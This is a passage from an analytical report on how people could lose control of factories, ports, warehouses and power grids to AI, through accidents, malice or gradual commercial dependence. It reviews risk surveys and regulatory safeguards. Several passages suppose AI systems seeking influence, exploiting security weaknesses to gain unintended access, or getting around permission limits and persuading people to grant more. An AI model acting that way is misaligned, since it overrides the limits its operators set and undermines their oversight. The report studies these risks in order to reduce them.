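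This case is hard to assign to one route. The agents were carrying out an attack that people had asked for and went too far, which sounds like an accident. But they also took steps that looked deliberate against people nobody had told them to target, which sounds more like malice. The institute's repairs help in either case. The distinction would matter if an AI system went on to look for ways around those repairs, because it might also conceal the cause of a failure, a problem investigators don't usually face with a broken crane.

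Misaligned AI also makes liability unclear. Nobody can fine or imprison the system, so any penalty falls on the developer who trained it or the operator who deployed it. Each may say the other should have prevented the harm.

### Careless, malicious or neither

Suppose a company knows that a reserve crew would protect the public and dismisses it anyway to save money. An old American court case helps to judge this. A barge broke loose and sank in New York harbor while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

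*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

For the imaginary warehouse's reserve crew, *B* is $624,000 a year. If *L* includes everyone's losses from a bad failure, *P* × *L* is $1.1 million, which is more than the crew costs, so dismissing the crew is careless. If *L* includes only the company's own losses, *P* × *L* is $100,000, and dismissing the crew is good management. A court that refuses to compensate customers' financial losses will tend to use the second figure, which leaves the company no legal reason to keep the crew.

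A manager who has seen these figures and goes ahead is worse than careless, because she knowingly accepts a risk to others. Chin cites a classification of AI risks by who is accountable, which calls this "willful indifference" and separates it from criminal use. The manager is still not malicious, because she would be relieved to learn that the failure would never happen, whereas a saboteur would be disappointed.

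Her attitude affects how much blame she deserves, but not which route the loss follows. If the robots collide because nobody was watching them, the loss begins with a fault and follows the accident route, however coldly she made the decision. The same decision contributes to the commercial route if nothing fails and the town becomes unable to manage without the software.

Suppliers that try to make their customers dependent are harder to classify. A robot maker might leave out manual controls so that factories cannot easily switch to a competitor. It intends each customer to lose some control, but it does so to keep the contract, and companies commonly and lawfully try to retain customers this way. This seems to belong to the commercial route until the supplier uses its position as a threat, for instance by refusing to restart a country's factories unless the government changes a law.

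In everyday speech an accident is any unintended harm, so the commercial route counts as one, as damage to the ozone layer did. The accident route covers only harm caused by a fault, an error or an unforeseen interaction. People could lose control slowly without any of these, if everyone could see the loss coming and each company calculated its own savings correctly.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competing firms automate too much even when they foresee the result. Many companies probably also make the mistake of believing that pickers would be easy to rehire. Better forecasts would correct that belief without changing the incentive to automate.

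### A separate route or only preparation

Commerce is a separate route because it could cost people control even if accidents and malice were removed. Suppose robots never failed, no outsider could hijack them, and every AI system followed its owner's instructions. Accidents and attacks would largely disappear, but companies would automate faster, because reliable robots need fewer attendants and secure ones are easier to trust with important work. People would sooner lose the skills and manual equipment they could fall back on. If preventing accidents and attacks can speed up that loss, it is hard to treat the loss as merely a part of either problem.

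Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis also supports treating the commercial route as a separate category. They describe catastrophes as a chain in which a dangerous process causes widespread damage and recovery then fails. In their chain for permanent disempowerment, authority passes to AI systems, people gradually lose the ability to act, and eventually they have no realistic way to restore it. No step in this second chain is a disaster, so an inspector looking for accidents and attacks would find nothing to report.

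The opposing view is that dependence on commercial automation only worsens the harm from accidents and attacks. The manager of the imaginary warehouse loses nothing on an ordinary day. She and her customers suffer only when the software fails or someone attacks it, and then the harm belongs to the accident or malice route. On this view, listing dependence as a third route counts the same harm twice. Christiano objected similarly to the production web, which he thought was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

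Chin's description of gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, fits this view well. His example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American stock indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. A large sell order set off the fall, and automated trading programs amplified it. Traders had handed their work to such programs over many years, but the damage began with an unforeseen interaction and took only minutes.

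Most sudden physical harm from automation would probably happen this way, with commerce determining how bad it gets. But the argument assumes that people would want to take back control only when something goes wrong, and they might also change their minds. Voters could decide that a port should give priority to food over machine parts, or that a data center's electricity should go to homes, while every machine is working and nobody is attacking anything. If they then discover that the change would cause months of shortages, they have lost control without any accident or hostile act.

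The American rule on foreign robots is a small example of a government changing course while doing so causes little disruption. Officials could bar new models because few businesses rely on them, but they still left existing robots in use and allowed their makers to keep updating the software until at least 2029. If foreign humanoids already loaded most of the country's trucks, officials would have the same legal powers, but using those powers might leave shops without goods.

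## Which route is likelier, and how the routes combine

Nobody can say with much confidence which route is most likely. No country has lost control of its factories or power plants to machines, so there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, and that experts often rely on their best guesses instead. Most of these guesses are about extinction or disaster in general, and few separate a slow loss of control through commercial automation from accidents and attacks.

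### What researchers thought in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was an early attempt to compare possible causes of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It reports answers from 75 of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who were contacted in August 2020. The researchers had to suppose that such a catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or "other scenarios", had caused it. The last column below applies this report's definitions of the three routes.

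| Scenario | What happens | Closest route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Malice |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose all of theirs | Malice |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and people permanently lose some influence | Commerce |
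| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI | Malice |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe | Malice |

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 percent each. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6.

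Adding up the scenarios would make malice look most likely, mainly because four of the five belong to that route and none is an ordinary accident. The survey also didn't count a case under part 1 if either of the two scenarios about influence-seeking or hostile AI also occurred. If companies had gradually handed most of the economy to AI systems that then seized the rest, only the seizure would have counted. In replies to readers, Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly separate and called the results "signposts". The survey came before Critch's production web and the paper on gradual disempowerment, so it is best read as a record of what one research community thought in 2020.

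### Newer surveys

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks separately. The specialists estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and participants could revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons.

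| Risk | Relation to the three routes | Chance if current practices continue | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Mixes accident and malice | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malice | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Commerce or malice | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Can contribute to all three | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | Mostly malice | about 17% | 9% |

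"Competitive dynamics" refers to AI developers and governments racing to release systems, not to companies automating their warehouses. "Loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI, is closer to the commercial route. The specialists did not place it among the five most severe risks.

That ranking is weak evidence about the long run, because Saeri and colleagues asked only about the next five years, while the commercial route would probably take decades. They also warn that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic threshold than a gradual social change. Different people rated different risks, because each specialist answered only for the fields they knew. The estimates also can't be parts of one total, since 18 of the 24 risks received at least 10 percent each, which adds up to at least 180 percent.

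*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, comes closer to comparing accidents with attacks. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 70 percent. The likely causes participants named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, along with cyberattacks. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization.

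This puts accident and malice at about the same likelihood, but the question covered only events, which excluded the commercial route. A region could slowly lose the ability to run its warehouses by hand without any such event. The threshold of 50 deaths is also far less severe than losing control of a country's infrastructure.

Some surveys group several causes together, so their results can't show how likely each one is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which surveyed AI models instead of people, has a category called "AI race" that includes both automated warfare in which accidents get out of hand and companies automating labor until people depend on AI.

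Over the next few years, accidents and attacks are probably more likely than commerce alone to make people lose control of physical infrastructure. Both already happen on a small scale, whereas owners and governments can still change course in most automated industries. Existing surveys give no good reason to rank one route above another over several decades.

### What individual estimates measure

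David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives one of the highest estimates among people who worry about the slow route. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. He thinks competition could bring this about even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

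He is less certain about the details than readers might infer from the number. He expects people to live in luxury, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy grows so large that land or power becomes scarce. But he told Wiblin that people could plausibly keep a small share of the wealth forever, and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other estimates of p(doom), a loose term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99 percent and Elon Musk about 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20 percent, but says that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, declines to give a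 number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These people are estimating different things, so it would be a mistake to rank them from most to least worried. If people in 2100 were rich and healthy but had no say over what machines did with the world, Duvenaud might well count that as doom. The Forecasting Research Institute would not count it as a global catastrophe, which it defines as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. One person could therefore, without contradiction, put the probability at 75 percent under Duvenaud's definition and 5 percent under the institute's.

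Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent on nearly the same question, asked of the audience before a Harvard event about AI risk. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

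None of these figures is an estimate for the commercial route alone. Davidson's guess about aligned AI leaving everyone powerless comes closest, but it only compares that outcome with others. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for gradual disempowerment and describes itself as very uncertain, partly because the possibility is hard to separate from that of AI systems seeking power.

### The state of vulnerability

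Stix and colleagues describe one way the routes could combine. In what they call a *state of vulnerability*, an AI system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it, or could get that access by itself. Access includes resources, connections to other systems and permission to act.

Suppose a port operator lets an AI system recommend where to stack containers. The recommendations are good, so the operator lets the system move the cranes, then order fuel and repairs, and eventually redirect ships. Each permission saves money and nothing goes wrong, but a serious fault could now close the port. If the same system ran most of a country's ports, the country might be vulnerable.

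People create the danger in this example, but an AI system could also create it by exploiting a security weakness to get access that nobody meant to give it. Stix and colleagues argue that the trigger in either case would be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault in a system whose goals are not the problem. Their example of such a malfunction is older GPT language models, which responded to one very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute".

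They think society will probably become vulnerable at some point. AI systems are becoming more capable, so companies and governments have more to gain by giving them wider permissions in places where mistakes are dangerous. Even organizations that start out careful may grant these permissions as the benefits grow or rivals move ahead.

This part of the argument is fairly convincing, since Google's cooling and Amazon's purchasing moved in that direction for ordinary business reasons. But data center operators have recently become a little less willing to let AI adjust settings. Heavy automation also doesn't always create vulnerability. If a thousand companies each depended on a separate program with narrow permissions, no single fault would stop them all. The danger would be much greater if they all used one supplier's model.

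Stix and colleagues go further and argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability end in loss of control, because even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction. This is less convincing, because most malfunctions are not catastrophic. People can usually deal with a crane that stops or a chatbot that explains the wrong word.

The argument also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a catastrophic fault stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in *n* years would be

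1 − 0.99^*n*

A constant 1 percent yearly risk of losing control adds up to about 10 percent after ten years and 63 percent after a century. But if engineers halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total would never rise above about 18 percent. Loss of control becomes nearly certain only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling fast enough.

Stix and colleagues also consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, but their study excluded human disempowerment, so this claim isn't evidence that the commercial route can't happen.

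### Why the routes are not rivals

In a state of vulnerability, commercial pressure may create the danger before an accident or a hostile AI system causes the damage. An invented example shows how this affects the total risk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of heavy automation, meaning that most factories, freight and power plants can no longer run without their software. The chances of losing control are then as follows:

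| How control is lost | With heavy automation | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial drift, with no accident or attack | 10% | 0% |
| Accident | 5% | 1% |
| Malice | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 20% | 2% |

All these numbers are made up, and the totals assume that only one of the three can happen. If *h* is the chance of heavy automation, then

*total risk = h × 20% + (1 − h) × 2%*

If *h*, the chance of heavy automation, is 50 percent, the total is 11 percent, with 5 points from drift and 3 each from accident and malice. Halving *h* to 25 percent would reduce the total to 6.5 percent. Drift would account for 2.5 points of that 4.5-point fall. Accident and malice together would account for the other 2, even with no improvement in machine reliability or in defenses against attackers.

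Someone who thinks drift is very unlikely still has a reason to care about automation. If the chance of drift under heavy automation were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the total risk would be 6.5 percent. Halving the chance of heavy automation would reduce it to 4.25 percent, and nearly nine tenths of that reduction would come from lower risks of accident and malice.

Preventing accidents and attacks can also increase commercial automation. In the original example, halving the risks of accident and malice, both with and without heavy automation, would cut the total from 11 to 8 percent. But if more companies automated because machines were safer, and the chance of heavy automation rose to 70 percent, the total would be 10.8 percent, and almost all the benefit would be lost.

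An accident or attack could also lead to more automation. Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence can weaken protection against catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. After a cyberattack, for example, a government might let software defend the power grid without human approval because people had reacted too slowly.

Assuming that only one kind of loss can happen makes little difference. If the three kinds were independent and could occur together, the chance of at least one would be 10.4 percent instead of 11. The assumption that automation itself raises the risks of accident and malice matters more. Rapid progress in AI may instead cause both the automation and the extra danger. In that case, slowing automation without slowing AI might leave accident and malice at 3 percent each, and the total would fall only to 8.5 percent.

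### The numbers nobody has

Forecasts offer some support for making the risk conditional on how AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 in two possible futures. Their median estimate is 2 percent if AI remains only a capable assistant through 2030, and 10 percent if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. But these futures differ in what AI can do, not in how much work companies give it, so the estimates can't replace the invented numbers.

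The chance of heavy automation is hard to estimate because forecasters disagree about when machines could do the remaining work, as Cotra and Lee do about self-sufficient AI. There is also no agreement on how much automation counts as heavy.

Accident records can help estimate how often individual robots or warehouses fail. They are much less useful for estimating how often thousands would fail together, because that has rarely happened and software updates keep changing the machines. It is even harder to estimate how often attacks will happen, since attackers look for new weaknesses when defenders fix the old ones. A test on a simulated network can show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone will try it.

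The chance that commercial drift alone would lead people to lose control is the hardest to measure, because no economy has run mostly without human labor. Existing data can't rule out either a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance under heavy automation. With everything else in the example unchanged, raising that chance from 1 to 30 percent raises the total risk from 6.5 to 21 percent.

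## Where the process could be stopped, and at what cost

People can judge whether a precaution is worth taking without knowing exactly how likely commercial automation is to lead to a loss of control over infrastructure. They could intervene when a company decides to automate, when it gives software new permissions, when it dismisses the workers who could take over, or when it chooses a supplier. Measures for each of these points already exist, though most were designed for other purposes.

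### Dockworkers' contracts

Some of the strictest limits on automation in the United States are in a labor contract. The International Longshoremen's Association, the union for dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, held a three-day strike in October 2024 and then spent months negotiating over automation. In February 2025, its members ratified the contract, which lasts six years and covers about 35 ports.

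The *Master Contract* published by the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", until September 30, 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may remotely operate the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but a union operator must control the cargo's movement on new ones. Each new crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

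An employer that wants to introduce other labor-saving technology has to notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree on staffing, a joint committee then has 30 days to settle whatever remains, and an arbitrator decides anything still unresolved. The union can therefore delay most machines and bargain over them, but can't veto them.

An employer that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is roughly the base pay of 32 full-time operators at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so breaking the rules on a few cranes would cost more than it saved. A large terminal might save more than the penalty, but the union may withhold labor from an employer that refuses to acknowledge a violation.

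Under the contract, operators still move containers and union clerks still track them, which preserves some human fallback. But the contract is meant to protect jobs, and its technology rules don't require terminals to be able to work without computers. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where one worker can already handle several semi-automated cranes by video. The jobs the deal adds there will be in maintenance, so they won't give anyone practice at moving containers.

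The contract also binds only the parties to it. In April 2025, union members found semi-automated cranes going up at a terminal in Norfolk, Virginia, "without any prior notice", according to the union's lawsuit (WHRO, *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations*, 2025). The union sued the Virginia Port Authority, a state agency, which argued that the contract didn't bind it because a separate operating company employed the dockworkers. A federal judge dismissed the case, mainly on technical grounds, and the union can file again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

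The cost of these limits depends on how well the banned machines would have worked. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO, reports that some terminal operators said automated equipment stacked containers more densely, while others said it moved them more slowly. Some operators also told GAO that automation could take a decade or two to pay for itself, according to S&P Global. The contract may therefore have cost ports little so far, but it could cost them more as the machines improve. In May 2026 the engineering company ABB introduced a system that lets one person in an office supervise several ship cranes, according to MarineLink's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026).

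Employers also agreed to a 62 percent raise over six years. *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the union's president valued the whole contract at about $35 billion. No published estimate separates what employers paid for labor peace from what they paid for the freedom to add technology.

Three terminals on the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, are fully automated, according to CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike*. Workers there still have considerable power. In November 2026, about 250 unarmed watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach came close to striking, and thousands of dockworkers and clerks were expected to honor their picket line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal*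 (2026). The watchmen are only about 2 percent of the union's workforce at the two ports. If machines did the other workers' jobs, a picket line of watchmen would stop much less cargo.

A union may also accept money instead of a restriction. When containers began to replace loose cargo, a 1960 arbitration award made employers pay between 35 cents and $1 per ton for containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Employers still pay container royalties. The payments compensated dockworkers but didn't preserve the old way of loading ships.

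### Taxes and liability

A tax on automation could also raise money without preserving human fallback. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on each automated task could make a firm count the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals:

*tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)*

In the earlier example with seven firms, this comes to 0.30, or 30 percent of the wage. Each firm would then automate the most profitable 35 percent of its tasks instead of 65 percent. A real government would have trouble estimating ℓ, which would differ between industries.

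South Korea's so-called robot tax of 2017 only reduced a tax deduction for investment in automation, by up to two percentage points, and did not tax robots themselves. South Korea still has far more robots per factory worker than China, Germany or the United States.

A charge on companies that lack human fallback would be better targeted than a tax on robots. The imaginary warehouse saves $624,000 a year by dismissing its ten reserve pickers, but its own expected losses rise by $100,000, so it gains $524,000. An annual charge of more than that on warehouses without a reserve crew would make it keep the pickers, as would a subsidy of the same size for warehouses that have one. Society as a whole would be $476,000 a year better off. Inspectors would have to check that the crew could really do the work, because the warehouse might otherwise hire ten untrained people just to meet the requirement.

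Liability could have the same effect if the warehouse had to compensate everyone harmed by a bad failure. It would face an $11 million bill about once in ten years, or $1.1 million a year on average, and the crew would be worth its wages. But if the company could pay only $5 million before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $500,000 a year and it would still dismiss the crew. Compulsory insurance could solve this problem, provided that insurers could pay the full amount and charged less to warehouses with a tested reserve.

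The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim compensation under them for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a shortage that leaves store shelves empty for a week.

### Limits on what software may do

A company that has decided to automate can still limit what the software controls. Stix and colleagues recommend examining an AI system's *deployment context* (its task and where it does that task), its *affordances* (the resources and connections through which it can act), and its *permissions* (what it may do with them). They chose these partly because people can restrict them now, while researchers still disagree about which AI abilities could lead to loss of control.

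The same software can need very different treatment in different places. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and complexity or lack of time could let the failure spread. A warehouse that sells boots would probably not qualify, but it might if it also supplied most of a region's hospitals, particularly if they kept little stock. The manager would therefore need to know what else would fail along with her warehouse, including other warehouses that use the same supplier's software.

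For affordances and permissions, the rule is to give the system only what it needs for its task. Applied to the imaginary warehouse, that might mean:

| What the software could do | Needed? | Possible limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record where goods are | Yes | Staff keep a daily copy that the software can't change |
| Direct the robots | Yes | A separate controller enforces speed limits and keeps robots away from people |
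| Order trucks and supplies | Yes | It can use approved firms and spend up to a daily limit |
| Decide which orders go first | Yes | The manager can change the priorities at any time |
| Install its own updates | No | Staff test each update in one aisle first |
| Browse the internet | No | It has no access |

Most of these limits cause little disruption on an ordinary day. The spending limit could delay a delivery when fuel prices jump, and testing updates would postpone improvements. Companies face commercial pressure to relax such limits, and Stix and colleagues warn that more capable systems might get around them or persuade people to grant extra permissions.

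The main weakness of these recommendations for the commercial route is that the warehouse could follow all of them and still have nobody who could pick an order. The three questions cover what the AI system might do, but not what people can still do without it. A company could add a fourth question to each review: who would do the work if we withdrew this permission tomorrow? Stix and colleagues already suggest repeating the review at set intervals, so the extra question would add little paperwork, though acting on the answer could cost much more.

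### European rules on machines and AI

The European Union regulates automated equipment in more detail than most governments. Its Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, covers robots and other machines with software that learns or acts autonomously. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. A supervisor must also be able to stop a self-driving machine remotely or bring it to a safe state. Some learning systems that perform safety functions need approval from an outside body.

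These requirements would make it easier to stop the robots in the imaginary warehouse. But they apply to each machine, so they don't require the warehouse to have shelves that people can reach or workers who know how to use them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the organization using it must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

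Training the overseers could slow the loss of skill, but a person can be competent to supervise software without being able to do the work it automates. The infrastructure category also leaves out ordinary warehouse software and factory scheduling. Neither law addresses how many sites in a region depend on the same system.

Another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, comes closer to doing so. It requires governments to assess how essential sectors depend on one another. Organizations they designate as critical, which can include large food distributors, must plan how they would keep operating or recover after a disruption. A government could use these plans to ask whether people could run a food warehouse by hand, but the directive doesn't set a minimum level of human fallback.

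### Requiring people to practice

Nuclear power plants already have such a minimum. American rules generally require at least four licensed operators on each shift for a single running reactor, two of them senior. To keep a license active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Operators also take regular simulator tests. The plant must also have controls outside the main control room that can shut the reactor down.

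On February 25, 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The system had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed at the time because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. Regulators later required plants to install backup equipment independent of the main shutdown system. Salem is good evidence for keeping both trained people and a separate way to stop a machine.

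The cost is modest for a plant of that size. Filling four positions around the clock might take 25 people, allowing for training time. At $200,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year, or about 1.6 percent of a large reactor's $320 million in electricity sales. Smaller reactors earn less, so their developers have a reason to ask for fewer operators. In 2021 the US regulator accepted a plan from the company NuScale for three operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room.

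Nuclear operators mainly need to be able to shut a reactor down safely, because other power plants can replace the electricity, whereas pilots have to keep flying. American airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and since 2019 their simulator training has had to include flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the problem that preceded the Air France crash. The finding that recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill supports these rules, but it doesn't show how many accidents the rules have prevented.

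Power grids offer the clearest example of people taking over and restoring a service. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them.

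North American grid operators have to prepare for a similar loss of their control centers. Reliability standards require a backup center that can take over within two hours, and operators must test it every year by running it for at least two hours. They also train every year to restart the grid after a blackout. But the backup center has its own computers, so passing the test doesn't prove that people could run the grid without software.

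A warehouse could run a similar drill without copying the whole nuclear system. Twice a year, staff might turn off the picking software for four hours and try to ship only medicine and food. If the warehouse normally earned $20,000 an hour and fell to 30 percent of that, each drill would cost $56,000 in lost or delayed sales. This hypothetical warehouse would fail its first drill completely because staff couldn't find the goods, a problem that would be much cheaper to discover before the builders narrowed the aisles.

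### The American block on foreign robots

Most of these measures do not change the supplier's power over its robots. One exception is the FCC's July 2026 block on new foreign-made mobile robots, which was partly a response to the danger of hacking. The agency blocks these robots by withholding the approval that many wireless devices need before companies can sell them.

The rule covers ground robots over 4.4 pounds that sense their surroundings, connect to a network and use software to navigate or carry out remote commands. That includes humanoids, robot dogs and many household vacuum cleaners. To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, with domestic parts making up more than 65 percent of its total component cost, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*.

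IDC modeled what would happen if the restriction lasted until 2030. It compared American sales in that worst case with its earlier forecast:

| Type of robot | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 41% | 58% |
| Professional and commercial robots | 29% | 43% |
| Household cleaning robots | 4% | 18% |

Suppliers would lose more than $6 billion in American revenue from 2026 to 2030. IDC expects Chinese makers to send more robots to Europe instead, while American makers won't mass-produce humanoids until the end of 2028. The restriction could therefore let American warehouses fall back on human workers for a few more years, although that was not its aim.

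American humanoid makers depend on Chinese motors, batteries and rare earth materials. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) argues that the rule can restrict where companies assemble robots but not where the parts come from. That claim is too strong, because the 65 percent test does limit foreign parts. But those parts could still make up as much as 35 percent of the cost, and a robot missing even one cheap motor is useless.

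The government also grants exemptions. By September 18, it had approved mobile robots from Sweden's Husqvarna and India's ANSCER after reviewing the robots' security and the companies' plans to move production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. In October it exempted more products, including all automated guided vehicles from South Korea's T-Robotics, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). These exemptions will reduce the cost of the restriction and perhaps also the protection it provides.

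The rule makes it harder for a foreign supplier to gain control of robots in the United States, but a warehouse could become just as dependent on an American supplier. With fewer sellers to choose from, the warehouse might have more trouble switching. A different rule could require every supplier, foreign or American, to let customers refuse an update, go back to an earlier version and run the robots without an internet connection. Suppliers would have to support more versions of their software, and customers that refused updates could miss security fixes.

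### Whether production would move elsewhere

Binder argues that governments could slow an industrial explosion but would have great trouble stopping it. If one American state restricted robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country from acquiring the technology. Any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production.

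This is a strong argument against relying on a national ban on automated factories. It is weaker for infrastructure that has to be close to its users. A company can't serve London's next-day grocery orders from a warehouse in Shanghai, and a power grid can't move. Ports are in between, because shippers can choose another port. The dockworkers' contract reduces that problem by setting the same basic rules from Maine to Texas, although some cargo could still go through Canada or the West Coast.

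The best reply to Binder is that countries could require human backup for the machines without banning them. In the one-product economy described earlier, 44 percent of output is left for growth. Suppose one country spent 2 percent of its output on reserve crews, manual controls and drills. Its growth rate would fall from about 0.73 to 0.70 a year, and its doubling time would rise by about two and a half weeks. After two years, a rival that spent nothing on these measures would be 7 percent larger than the first country. If the first country had stopped growing instead, the rival would be four times as large.

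The gap would still grow to about 40 percent in ten years, and a government that feared war might respond by exempting arms factories or abandoning the rule. Human fallback could also cost much more than 2 percent in an economy with few human workers, because someone would have to train people for jobs that no longer existed.

Countries can spread rules by making access to their markets conditional on them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less attractive. The FCC's exemptions depend on a similar bargain, in which robot makers offer to move production to the United States in return for permission to sell there. A country with a large market could ask for manual controls instead of a local factory. This would work for the robots it imports, but it wouldn't stop another country from building as many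 robots as it liked for its own use.

### Warning signs that someone could measure

Governments would need to know when human fallback was becoming scarce. Several indicators would help, though existing data cover only parts of the problem:

| Indicator | How to measure it | Who collects it today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual operation possible | Switch off the software in a drill and record the output and how many hours staff can keep it up | Some companies privately; there appears to be no regular public count for warehouses or factories |
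| Time to restore human operation | Time how long staff take to reach an agreed minimum output | Grid operators test the switch to a backup control center; few others have to report anything similar |
| Recent practice | Hours each worker has spent at the controls in the past three months | Nuclear plants, and airlines in a different form |
| People per unit of output | Divide hours worked by parcels, containers or megawatt-hours | Statistical agencies for whole industries; some ports |
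| Dependence on one supplier | Find the share of a region's capacity that one supplier could stop | Apparently nobody for robots; market researchers mainly count sales |

The number of people per unit of output is the easiest measure to obtain. For example, USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) requires ports to report their rosters and hours worked to an industry database from October 2025. Someone with access could compare those hours with the number of containers each port handles. But the ratio also falls when a port becomes better organized, and it can stay high while workers forget how to manage without the software. The ratio would be most useful for choosing which sites to test first.

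A drill gives better evidence, and Chin and colleagues' four conditions for control suggest what it should cover. Staff should be able to change the goal, such as by putting medicine ahead of clothing. They also need readings they can trust when the main system is off, enough people and tools to do the work, and pay rules that don't penalize them for interrupting normal production. A company that announced the drill a month ahead could bring in retired pickers to pass it, so inspectors would need to choose some dates themselves.

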